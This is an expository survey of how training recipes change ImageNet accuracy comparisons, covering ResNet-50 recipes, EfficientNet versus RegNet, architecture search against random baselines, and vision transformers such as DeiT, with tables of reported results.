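Bello and colleagues wanted to make ResNets that could rival EfficientNet, a later family of networks. Wightman and colleagues had the narrower aim of finding the best recipe they could for an unmodified ResNet-50 tested on 224-by-224-pixel images. They published three recipes with different training lengths. The "older baseline" below is the version that the PyTorch library had long distributed.

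| Setting | Older baseline | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 90 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Training image width | 224 | 224 | 224 | 160 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | LAMB | LAMB | LAMB |
| Batch size | 256 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 | none | none |
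| Stochastic depth | none | 0.05 | 0.05 | none |
| Repeated augmentation | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mixup strength | none | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 78.1 |

LAMB is based on Adam, so its weight decays aren't comparable with the baseline's. Repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of the same image into a batch. All three recipes also use RandAugment, CutMix (which pastes a patch of one image onto another) and a yes-or-no loss for each class, and none uses dropout.

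Some of the 4.3-point gain comes from more computing, since A1 makes nearly seven times as many passes over the training data as the baseline. But more computing can't explain all of it, because A3 does 2.0 points better than the baseline while processing just over half as many pixels in total. About 0.3 points of A3's gain comes from cropping the test images less tightly.

The 80.4% is also slightly lucky. Over ten seeds, A1 averaged 80.24% with a standard deviation of 0.14 points.

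### Learning rate and weight decay

Wightman and colleagues varied A2's learning rate and weight decay under both the yes-or-no loss and the usual one. Every run used the same seed. Dashes mark combinations they didn't report.

| Loss and learning rate | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, 0.002 | – | 78.24 | 78.47 | – |
| Yes-or-no, 0.003 | – | 79.16 | 79.28 | – |
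| Yes-or-no, 0.005 | 79.66 | 79.85 | 79.73 | – |
| Yes-or-no, 0.008 | – | 79.63 | – | – |
| Usual, 0.002 | – | 77.37 | – | – |
| Usual, 0.003 | – | 78.22 | – | – |
| Usual, 0.005 | – | 79.18 | 79.23 | 79.31 |
| Usual, 0.008 | – | – | 79.12 | – |

Raising the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.005 at λ = 0.02 added 1.6 points with one loss and 1.8 with the other. Changing weight decay within a row never moved accuracy by more than 0.23 points. But the grid only covers weight decay values close to those that had already done well in earlier exploration, and none at or near zero, so it can't show that weight decay hardly matters.

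The team did test training without stochastic depth and without label smoothing. Removing stochastic depth lowered accuracy by 0.44 points in A1 but only 0.06 in A2, and adding it to A3 lowered accuracy by 0.49. Label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.16 points in A1 and lowered it by 0.27 in A2. These are single runs with all other settings fixed, and the smaller differences could be chance. Still, the pattern fits the ResNet-200 results, with the longest recipe benefiting most from extra regularisation.

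Weight decay, by contrast, is lower in the longer recipe. A1 trains for twice as long as A2 and uses half the weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter had also found on CIFAR-10 that the best weight decay is lower when training is longer.

### Other routes to 80%

ResNet-50 can reach about 80% without this particular set of regularisers. Wightman and colleagues also describe four recipes that use other optimisers and reach 79.4% to 80.0%. All four use dropout. Two use SGD with a weight decay of 0.00001, a tenth of the original value.

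PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes another recipe, which used SGD and 600 passes over the training data to raise the same baseline's accuracy from 76.13% to 80.86%. Longer training added 1.80 points, retuning weight decay added 0.53, and no other step added more than 0.37. Most of these figures are the best of three runs, and the post warns that listing the steps in sequence oversimplifies what happened. It also calls the 1.80 points misleading, because longer training would have helped the old recipe much less.

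The weight-decay step may partly repair an earlier one. The developers first raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5, along with a larger batch, and left weight decay at 0.0001. That made the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, five times larger. Their later search cut weight decay to 0.00002, which returned ηλ to its original value of 0.00001. They also switched off weight decay for the normalisation layers' parameters, so the 0.53-point gain has at least two causes. But some of it probably came from fixing a setting that no longer suited the new learning rate, which is the same problem that frozen removal has.

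The effect of label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 in one recipe is a poor guide to its effect in another. It raised accuracy by 1.3 points in Bello and colleagues' sequence, 0.4 in He and colleagues', 0.3 in PyTorch's and 0.2 in A1, but lowered it in A2.

### How much of each published lead survives

Wightman and colleagues trained other architectures with A1, A2 and A3 without adapting the settings, and listed the results beside each network's published accuracy. The leads below are each network's accuracy minus ResNet-50's in the same column, in percentage points. ResNeXt-50 splits its convolutions into parallel groups, SE-ResNet-50 adds squeeze-and-excitation, and SENet-154 is a much larger network with both features.

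| Network | Published lead | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| SENet-154 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Under A1, the three networks closest to ResNet-50 in size keep almost none of their lead over it. The figures are imprecise, since two single A1 runs of the same network would differ by more than about 0.4 points in one comparison out of 20. ResNet-50's 80.4% also came from a lucky run, and using its ten-seed average instead would raise every A1 lead by about 0.15 points. Even so, a lead of 0.3 or 0.5 points is far smaller than one of 3.2.

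ResNet-50-D lost the most because its published lead came mostly from its training recipe. Its 79.3% included He and colleagues' training refinements, while ResNet-50's 76.1% didn't. The "unmodified" ResNet-50 in these comparisons also has one of ResNet-D's layer changes. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-50 with that change reached 76.66%, and the rest of ResNet-D's changes added 0.50 points. The leads of 0.3 to 0.6 points under the three newer recipes are close to that, so the architectural gain seems to be real but small.

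An unfair baseline is a less likely explanation for ResNeXt-50's 1.5-point lead over ResNet-50, because both published accuracies come from the same software library. The new recipe helped ResNet-50 more, raising its accuracy by 4.3 points compared with 2.9 for ResNeXt-50. Under PyTorch's recipe, ResNeXt-50 reaches 81.20% and its lead is similarly small, at 0.34 points. An architecture can therefore have a real advantage under one recipe and almost none under another, so a single number can't describe its gain.

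The effect of squeeze-and-excitation is harder to judge. It added 0.7 points in ResNet-200, but in ResNet-50 it ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.1, depending on the recipe.

Gains from added depth held up better than those from any of these redesigned blocks. Under A1, ResNet-101 kept 1.1 points of its 1.3-point gain, and ResNet-152 kept 1.6 of 2.2. But the added layers require more computation, whereas ResNet-50-D and ResNeXt-50 need only slightly more than ResNet-50.

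### A recipe tuned on ResNet-50

The comparison favours ResNet-50, because Wightman and colleagues tuned A1 only on that model. They acknowledge that larger networks benefit from more regularisation and that their recipes aren't ideal for other models.

SENet-154 reached 81.9% with A3, 81.8% with A2 and 81.7% with A1, so six times as many passes on larger training images did not improve its accuracy. ResNet-50 improved by 2.3 points over the same range. SENet-154 has 115 million weights, more than four times as many as ResNet-50, and was probably overfitting under settings chosen for the smaller network. Part of its lost lead therefore reflects poor tuning.

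The team trained ResNet-152 with plain A2, and it reached 81.8%, 2.0 points ahead of ResNet-50. With stronger RandAugment, mixup and stochastic depth, it reached 82.4%, increasing its lead to 2.6 points, more than the published 2.2. None of that lead depended on training ResNet-50 with an outdated recipe.

Most of the leads in the table shrink as the recipes get longer. ResNet-50 may catch up when it has more time to train, or the larger networks may need regularisers that the recipes don't include. The ResNet-152 result supports the second explanation, at least for large networks. ResNeXt-50 has about the same number of weights as ResNet-50, so it is less obvious that more regularisation would restore its lead. But the PyTorch developers say that every network they retrained except ResNet-50 could improve further with slightly different settings.

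A partial correction is to use each network's best result from the three recipes. ResNet-50-D then leads by 0.3 points, ResNeXt-50 by 0.1, SENet-154 by 1.5 and ResNet-152 by 1.6, while SE-ResNet-50 trails by 0.3. This correction changes little because all three recipes have the same bias. A fair figure for SENet-154 would require searching for the regularisers that suit it best. The published 5.2 points and A1's 1.3 are both poor substitutes.

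The published ranking of the two largest networks is also in doubt. SENet-154 was 3.0 points ahead of ResNet-152 in the published results, but under A1 it is 0.3 behind. With its stronger regularisation, ResNet-152 also beats SENet-154's best accuracy under the three recipes, although SENet-154 wasn't trained with that regularisation.

### Gains on other tasks

A better recipe could raise ImageNet accuracy without producing a more useful network. Bello and colleagues warn that training methods can be more task-specific than architectures, and the evidence on this is mixed.

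Wightman and colleagues took ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on five other datasets, optimising the settings for each. The A1 network had been 4.3 points better than the older baseline on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, its lead was 0.7 points at identifying species in photographs and 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, and the two networks were within 0.2 points of each other on the other three. Several of these datasets leave little room for improvement, with both networks above 97% on CIFAR-10 and on flowers.

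He and colleagues tried two harder tasks. In object detection, which finds objects and draws boxes around them, the score rose from 77.54 to 81.33 and mostly followed ImageNet accuracy. In segmentation, which labels every pixel, the score rose from 37.05 to 39.33 with ResNet-D, more efficient training settings and a cosine schedule. Adding label smoothing, mixup and distillation lowered it to 38.40. They suggest that training on softened labels blurs information about individual pixels.

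### ResNet-50 in 2025 and 2026

Progress on ResNet-50 has nearly stopped. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for timm, Wightman's library of image models, lists a ResNet-50-D from August 2024 that reaches 80.95% accuracy on 224-pixel images. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50d.ra4_e3600_r224_in1k*, its recipe combines settings from the A recipes and from MobileNet-V4, a much newer network. The model's label indicates 3,600 passes through ImageNet, six times as many as A1 uses, and its accuracy is about 0.25 points higher than that of a ResNet-50-D trained with A1. The changelog, whose last entry is from December 2025, lists no newer ResNet-50 weights.

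Testing that network on larger images raised its accuracy more than the extra training did. At 288 pixels it reaches 81.84%, nearly a point higher with the same weights. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* shows a similar effect for the A1 version of ResNet-101, which reaches 82.31% at 288 pixels, compared with 81.5% at 224. If two papers test at different image sizes, the difference between their reported results could therefore be off by almost a point.

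Older networks that had received less attention could still improve a lot. Hugging Face's *MobileNet Baselines* reports 75.4% accuracy for the original MobileNet, up from the published 70.6%, after 3,600 passes through the training set with no extra data or distillation.

Newer research mostly uses ResNet-50 as a testbed. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) compares optimisers over 100 passes, and the best version of its optimiser reaches 78.05%, against 77.42% for SGD. The A3 recipe reached 78.1% in 2021 with the same number of passes and smaller training images. The new optimiser may well be better than SGD, but the resulting ResNet-50 is no better than A3's.

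The 2021 recipes have become common starting points. *Motivation is Something You Need* (2026) builds its ImageNet training on A3, and *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the 80.86% PyTorch network as its teacher. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) includes ResNet-50s trained with A2, A3 and several other recipes as separate models.

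*PURe* (2025), which introduces a new kind of residual block, still copies its ImageNet baselines from the original ResNet paper. Its version of ResNet-18 reaches 78.21%. The old baseline probably doesn't account for the gain, because an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with the A1 recipe reaches only 71.5%.

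## New architectures trained without their recipes

An experimenter can train a new network with a plain recipe, rather than an old network with a new one, which gives f(A₂, T₁). If a record-holding architecture stays ahead under plain training, its lead can't have come only from its recipe. If it falls behind, the result is harder to interpret, because its designers may have chosen its layers to work with strong regularisation.

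### EfficientNet under a plain recipe

EfficientNet is a family of convolutional networks introduced in 2019. An automated search found the smallest, B0, and a scaling rule produced the larger ones by adding layers, widening them and using bigger images. The published recipe takes 350 passes through ImageNet and includes AutoAugment, a learned set of image distortions.

Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced a rival family, RegNet, in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020). They trained hundreds of random networks for ten passes each over the training data and looked for what the good ones had in common. Mainly, their layers got wider at a roughly constant rate from the start of the network to the end. RegNetY is the version with squeeze-and-excitation.

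To compare the architectures alone, RegNet's designers retrained EfficientNet with the RegNet recipe, which takes 100 passes through the training data and uses no regulariser except weight decay. They searched again for EfficientNet's learning rate and weight decay, so the test comes close to removing every other regulariser and retuning. Each row below pairs an EfficientNet with a RegNetY that needs about as much arithmetic per image. The last column shows EfficientNet's lead under the plain recipe.

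| EfficientNet | Published | Plain recipe | Change | RegNetY, plain recipe | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 76.3 | 75.1 | −1.2 | 74.1 | 1.0 |
| B1 | 78.8 | 75.9 | −2.9 | 75.5 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 79.8 | 76.6 | −3.2 | 76.3 | 0.3 |
| B3 | 81.1 | 77.5 | −3.6 | 78.0 | −0.5 |
| B4 | 82.6 | 78.8 | −3.8 | 79.4 | −0.6 |
| B5 | 83.3 | 78.5 | −4.8 | 79.9 | −1.4 |

The larger EfficientNets lost more accuracy under the plain recipe. The gain from B0 to B5 was 3.4 points, compared with 7.0 in the published results, and B5 scored slightly lower than B4 despite needing more than twice the arithmetic.

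Radosavovic and colleagues also restored parts of B0's original training recipe. With plain training, B0 reached 74.4% accuracy after 100 passes through the data and 75.0% after 250. Adding a method related to stochastic depth to the 250-pass training raised accuracy to 75.6%. The paper doesn't explain why the 74.4% differs from the 75.1% in the main comparison, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds.

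The paper's main claim is that RegNets outperform EfficientNets under comparable training while running up to five times faster on graphics processors. EfficientNet-B5 takes 504 milliseconds to classify 64 images. A RegNet without squeeze-and-excitation takes 94 milliseconds and is 0.8 points more accurate under the plain recipe. EfficientNet is slower because its layers produce much larger intermediate outputs, which the processor has to move in and out of memory. The training recipe affects a network's accuracy but not the time it takes per image. Under the plain recipe, B5 scored 78.5%, nearly five points below its published accuracy.

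The plain recipe also suited RegNet better than EfficientNet. RegNet's designers had relied on short, lightly regularised runs, and for each size they picked the best of 25 random configurations. RegNetY's lead over EfficientNet-B5 shrinks from 1.4 points on the original validation images to 0.2 on the 10,000 new images of ImageNet-V2. Some of the original lead may come from selection on the validation images, but the new set is too small to be sure.

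### The same networks under strong recipes

Bello and colleagues objected that an advantage found in short, unregularised training may not last with better training and larger networks. Their example was RegNet, whose best published accuracy was only 79.9%.

Wightman and colleagues also trained other architectures with their three ResNet-50 recipes. The longest recipe, A1, raised the accuracy of RegNetY-4GF, the RegNetY with 4 billion multiplications per image, from 79.4% to 81.5%. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.0%, about the same as its published 77.1%. B0 had less to gain because its published accuracy already came from a modern recipe. But B0 needs only a tenth of RegNetY-4GF's arithmetic, so EfficientNet-B4 is the fairer comparison.

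Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021), two of whom had worked on RegNet, provide a more direct test in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*. They trained both families with label smoothing, mixup, AutoAugment and weight averaging, using a weight decay of 0.00001 for EfficientNet and 0.00002 for RegNet. They reported the mean of three runs. In the next table, "strong recipe" refers to this training setup, and the RegNetY is the one that matches the 2020 network in size.

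| Recipe | Passes | EfficientNet-B4 | RegNetY-4GF | B4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 78.8 | 79.4 | −0.6 |
| Strong | 100 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 1.4 |
| Strong | 200 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 1.0 |
| Strong | 400 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 0.8 |
| A3 | 100 | 81.2 | 79.0 | 2.2 |
| A2 | 300 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 1.1 |
| A1 | 600 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 0.1 |

B4 trails RegNetY only under the plain recipe. With both trained for 100 passes, switching to the strong recipe added 3.2 points to B4 and 1.2 to RegNetY, so Bello and colleagues were right to doubt that the plain ranking would last. The number of weights doesn't explain B4's larger gain, because B4 has slightly fewer than RegNetY.

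The comparison is fairest under the strong recipe, which gives each family its own weight decay and roughly reproduces B4's published accuracy. A3 probably inflates B4's lead because it shrinks RegNetY's training images more than B4's. A1 probably understates that lead by regularising B4 too little, since B4 does worse with A1's 600 passes than with A2's 300.

Plain training had also hidden the benefit of a larger model. With the strong recipe, B5 beat the smaller B4 by 0.9 points after 100 passes and 0.7 after 200.

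RegNet kept a speed advantage, but a smaller one. In Dollár and colleagues' timings, one pass through ImageNet took 40.8 minutes for B5 and 16.4 for an enlarged RegNetY. After 200 passes, B5 reached 83.3% accuracy and the RegNetY 83.2%, so the RegNetY trained about 2.5 times as fast with nearly the same accuracy. In the 2020 paper's timings, the RegNetY matched to B5 was nearly five times as fast.

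### What plain training predicts

Plain training was a much better predictor of RegNetY's lead over ResNet-50, which was 2.6 points under the plain recipe and 2.6, 2.6 and 2.4 points after 100, 200 and 400 passes with the strong one. ResNeXt-50's lead over ResNet-50 was also similar under both recipes, at 1.3 points with the plain one and 1.0 to 1.2 with the strong one.

Under A1, the same leads were only 1.1 and 0.1 points. Wightman and colleagues had tuned A1 on ResNet-50, which reached only 79.5% under the strong recipe even after 400 passes, 0.9 points below its A1 result. The comparison is therefore probably biased towards ResNet-50 under A1 and against it under the strong recipe. If we take each network's best accuracy from these recipes, RegNetY-4GF leads ResNet-50 by 1.5 points.

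Plain training takes little compute, is easy to reproduce and leaves little room for a training recipe to give one network a hidden advantage. It seems to work well for comparing networks that gain about equally from regularisation, as ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and RegNetY did here. It can't show how much further a network would improve with the regularisers people use in practice, and EfficientNet gained the most from those.

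Training without tuned recipes can affect conclusions about design as well as rankings. From such runs, Radosavovic and colleagues concluded that inverted bottlenecks, blocks that are wider in the middle than at the ends, made RegNets slightly worse. They also found that 224-pixel images worked best for models of every size. Both findings went against EfficientNet's design.

A year later, Dollár and colleagues built RegNetZ around inverted bottlenecks. Under the strong recipe, it beat RegNetY by 1.1 to 1.7 points with the same amount of arithmetic and the same image size. A random search that could vary the image size found a RegNetY 0.4 to 0.6 points better than the 224-pixel one. RegNetZ differs from RegNetY in other ways, including its activation function, so the recipe may not be the reason inverted bottlenecks were judged differently this time. But a team that had tested designs only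 with plain training could easily have discarded inverted bottlenecks.

### Searched networks and random ones

EfficientNet-B0 came from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good architecture within a set defined by people. Papers on new search methods usually report a final accuracy, which depends on the search method, the set of architectures and the training recipe.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated the search from the rest. For each of eight methods, they ran the search eight times and also drew eight networks at random from the same set of possibilities. They trained both groups with the method's own recipe and compared average accuracies:

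relative improvement = 100 × (searched − random) / random

The comparisons covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three smaller datasets of sports, indoor scenes and flowers. The random networks did better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Across all 40, the mean improvement over the random networks was only 0.14%, and results ranged from a gain of 2.87% to a loss of 3.44%, both on CIFAR-100. Only PDARTS beat the random networks on every dataset.

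This is a weak baseline, because the searched networks only had to beat an average random network. A random search would be harder to beat, because it tries several networks and keeps the best. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) had already used one to isolate which parts of a search method matter. However, Yang and colleagues kept settings tuned on CIFAR-10 for all five datasets, so some of the failures on the other four may come from those settings.

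### Training additions against the searched design

Yang and colleagues then examined how much the training additions contributed. They drew eight random networks from the search space of DARTS, a widely used architecture-search method. A DARTS network is a stack of small modules called cells, and the search picks one of eight operations, such as a convolution or pooling, for each connection inside a cell.

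They trained the eight networks on CIFAR-10 with ten recipes. The simplest ran for 600 passes over the training data with every addition switched off. The most elaborate ran for 1,500 passes and used AutoAugment, cutout (which blanks out a square of the image), random dropping of paths through the network, an auxiliary classifier and more channels per layer.

The simplest and most elaborate recipes differed by over 3 points in accuracy. On the same dataset, the best search method beat random sampling by 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record.

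Not all of the 3 points come from the recipe, though. Extra channels make the network wider, which changes its architecture, and the auxiliary classifier adds layers during training. The simplest recipe also seems to have kept the usual weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show what weight decay contributed.

Searching the DARTS space for a better architecture could improve accuracy only slightly over a random choice. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from that space with the standard recipe. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%.

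Some of that spread comes from the random seed. When 32 networks were each trained with two different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and about a quarter of all pairs of networks switched order in the ranking. If the seed effects are normally distributed, they have a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. Real differences between architectures then have a standard deviation of about 0.20 points, so a search that found a network two standard deviations above average would gain only 0.4 points.

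Yang and colleagues also replaced the operations with a deliberately poor set, including large, inefficient convolutions. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure around the operations mattered more than the operations.

This limits what the study shows about architecture in general. People had already chosen the structure of the cells and how they stack, which are also part of the architecture, before any search began. The 3-point and 0.69-point figures therefore compare the recipe only with the small choices left to the program. A comparison across more varied designs could come out very differently.

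*Bag of Tricks for Neural Architecture Search* (2021), by researchers who work on search methods, acknowledges reports that these methods are unstable, sensitive to their own hyperparameters and often no better than random search.

### Searching for the recipe too

If the best recipe depends on the architecture, a search that fixes the recipe may miss good networks. *FBNetV3* (Dai, Wan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with two enlarged versions of ResNet-18, one wider and one deeper. The wider network was 0.25 points ahead with a weight decay of 0.0001, but the deeper one was 0.36 points ahead with 0.00001. If these are single runs and vary as much as ResNet-50's did, either lead could be luck, but the 0.61-point swing probably isn't.

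They searched for the architecture and training recipe together. The recipe covered the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, dropout, stochastic depth, mixup and weight averaging. With about 10¹⁷ architectures and 10⁷ recipes, they could train only a tiny fraction of the combinations. They therefore trained a small network to predict accuracy from a description of the architecture and recipe, and used its predictions to decide which combinations to try next. To save time, they searched on 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and scored candidates on images held out from the training set.

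They first tested the method on recipes alone, with the architecture fixed. The network was FBNetV2-L3, itself the product of an earlier search. A new recipe raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 79.9%. They then trained seven older networks with the same recipe:

| Network | Gain | Original recipe | Searched recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5.7 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 3.8 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
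| ResNet-152 | 3.6 | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 3.3 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.1 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 3.0 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| DenseNet-201 | 3.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| FBNetV2-L3 | 0.8 | 79.1 | 79.9 |

The recipe was made for FBNetV2-L3, yet that network gained the least, probably because its original recipe was already modern while the others started from old baselines. AlexNet's 5.7-point gain therefore reflects its dated baseline more than the power of the search.

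The search selected a weight decay of 0.000007, the lowest value in its range. A lower value might have done better, and the range didn't include zero, so even this unusually thorough search doesn't show whether the network needed weight decay.

In the joint search, the best recipe differed between networks. Dai and colleagues swapped the recipes of a smaller network, FBNetV3-B, and a larger one, FBNetV3-E:

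| Network | B's recipe | E's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| FBNetV3-B | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| FBNetV3-E | 80.8 | 81.3 |

The larger network, E, leads B by 1.5 points when each is trained with its own recipe, by 1.0 when both use B's and by 2.8 when both use E's. Sharing E's recipe nearly doubles the lead because B loses 1.3 points under it. This fits Dai and colleagues' observation that smaller networks tend to do better with less regularisation.

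FBNetV3 doesn't report what a search over architectures alone would have found with the same compute, so the benefit of searching architectures and training recipes jointly remains unclear. Distillation also complicates the comparison with EfficientNet. The published FBNetV3-E was trained with distillation and beats EfficientNet-B2, which was trained without it, by 1.0 point. When neither uses distillation, FBNetV3-E leads by 0.1 points, though it still needs 27% less arithmetic.

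### Search benchmarks with a fixed recipe

Some benchmarks avoid differences in training by giving every search method the same table of already trained networks. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes two that are still in use. NAS-Bench-101 covers 423,624 networks on CIFAR-10, each trained three times at each of four training lengths. NAS-Bench-201 covers 15,625 networks on three datasets. These tables make search methods comparable, but they don't show how a network would perform with a different weight decay. JAHS-Bench-201, a 2022 benchmark that *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) cites, is for searching architecture and hyperparameters together.

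Týbl (2025), in *Universal Neural Architecture Space*, takes a different approach, with a much broader search space and one recipe for every network in it. The space includes ResNet, EfficientNet and vision transformers. The recipe takes 150 passes with AdamW, a weight decay of 0.05, RandAugment and stochastic depth. These are the ImageNet accuracies for networks with 24 to 27 million weights:

| Network | Accuracy |
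|---|---|
| ResNet | 75.19 |
| EfficientNet | 80.52 |
| CoAtNet (convolution and attention combined) | 80.58 |
| Vision transformer | 80.64 |
| Best searched network | 81.15 |

The searched network leads the best hand-designed one by 0.51 points, a larger gap than chance usually produces between two single runs. Týbl argues that earlier results can't be compared in this way because the networks were trained with different recipes, and some were trained with the help of a larger teacher network.

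Týbl's ResNet reached 75.19%, 1.6 points below the 76.8% that ResNet-50 reached with Radosavovic and colleagues' 100 plain passes. The architecture may account for some of the difference, because Týbl changed the number of blocks to match the other networks. But the shared recipe also uses AdamW with strong weight decay, a common choice for transformers that may not suit this ResNet. If so, the recipe, which was meant to make the comparison fair, accounts for part of the ResNet's 5.3-point deficit to EfficientNet.

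## Convolutional networks compared with vision transformers

Under Týbl's shared training recipe, a vision transformer beat EfficientNet by only 0.12 points. Vision transformers were first known for needing huge datasets and later for outperforming convolutional networks, and training recipes contributed a lot to both reputations.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the architecture of language models to pictures. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Attention layers then mix information between patches. Each patch produces a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers, and the layer computes

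softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. The softmax turns the match scores between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1, so each patch receives a weighted average of the values from all patches in the image.

A convolutional network is more restricted than a vision transformer. Its filters cover a small neighbourhood and work the same way across the image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn these patterns from its training images, so researchers expected it to need more data, or stronger regularisation to stop it from memorising the data it had.

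### The same transformer with a new recipe

The first results fitted this expectation. ViT-B, with 86 million weights, reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on ImageNet alone, and 84.15% when first trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT dataset. The larger ViT-L did worse than ViT-B without the extra images (76.5%) and better with them (87.1%).

In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), Touvron, Cord and colleagues kept ViT-B's architecture but changed its training recipe, and called the result DeiT-B. They replaced dropout with stochastic depth, cut weight decay from 0.3 to 0.05, and added label smoothing and several kinds of augmentation. With the same 300 epochs of training on ImageNet alone, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.1%, a gain more than four-fifths as large as the one from the 300 million extra images.

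They also changed the recipe one part at a time. These accuracies are for 224-pixel images, before final training on larger ones. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle of the image.

| Change to DeiT-B's recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8 |
| Dropout added | 81.3 |
| No RandAugment | 79.6 |
| No repeated augmentation | 76.5 |
| No mixup or CutMix | 75.8 |
| No random erasing | 4.3 |
| No stochastic depth | 3.4 |

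The last two rows are weak evidence that the network can't work without its regularisers. They come from frozen removal, which leaves the other settings unchanged, and Touvron and colleagues warn that those settings may not have suited the runs that failed. Later teams trained the same architecture without random erasing, and often without stochastic depth, and it learned normally. Those teams also capped unusually large gradients, which DeiT's recipe doesn't do, so the two failures probably came from unstable training rather than overfitting.

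In the paper, Touvron and colleagues also retrained RegNetY convolutional networks with a recipe similar to DeiT's. RegNetY-16GF, which is about the size of DeiT-B, had a published accuracy of 80.4%, 1.4 points below DeiT-B. Retraining raised it to 82.9%, 1.1 points above DeiT-B. The smaller RegNetY-4GF had a published accuracy 0.4 points below that of DeiT-S, which has 22 million weights, but was 0.2 points above it after retraining.

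### Dropout and stochastic depth as the data grows

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, trained vision transformers of several sizes with 28 recipes each. The recipes combined seven levels of augmentation, two strengths of weight decay, and either both dropout and stochastic depth or neither. For each network, they compared the best of the 14 runs with dropout and stochastic depth to the best of the 14 without. This gave both settings the same tuning budget and allowed augmentation and weight decay to differ between them, but the peak learning rate stayed at 0.001.

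On ImageNet, almost any regularisation or augmentation helped. On ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, dropout and stochastic depth almost always lowered accuracy. The effect of augmentation depended on the length of training. With 30 passes, which take about as much computation as 300 passes through ImageNet, augmentation hurt all but the largest networks. With 300 passes, it helped more of them but still hurt the smaller ones.

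Steiner and colleagues estimate that good regularisation and augmentation help about as much as ten times more data. They didn't train plain ResNets, so their experiment doesn't show that transformers need this help more than convolutional networks do. They also always turned dropout and stochastic depth on or off together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A small transformer can do well without dropout or stochastic depth, even when trained only on ImageNet. In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) used neither of those two when they trained ViT-S, which is the same size as DeiT-S, but they did use weight decay and light augmentation. They also made small changes to the network, such as averaging over all patches before the final prediction. The model reached 76.5% accuracy after 90 epochs and 80.0% after 300.

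Without RandAugment and mixup, the same network gained almost nothing from longer training, reaching 73.6% after 90 passes and 73.7% after 300. This resembles what Hernández-García and König found for convolutional networks, where augmentation did more than dropout and weight decay. But Beyer and colleagues never removed weight decay, and on small datasets a vision transformer can be more sensitive than a ResNet to the strength of weight decay.

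The belief that large transformers need huge datasets also depended on the training recipe. When trained on ImageNet alone with Steiner and colleagues' recipes, ViT-L reached 74.0%, 4.7 points below the smaller ViT-B. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 83.0% for ViT-L and 82.2% for ViT-B, using the same images and a better recipe. This ViT-L result is one point below the 84.0% the model reached in Steiner and colleagues' study after training on ImageNet-21k.

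### Two networks and two recipes

Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has nearly as many weights. They tuned a separate training recipe for each network, A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S, with the same batch size and 300 epochs for both.

| Network | A2, usual images | T2, usual images | A2, ImageNet-V2 | T2, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
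| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

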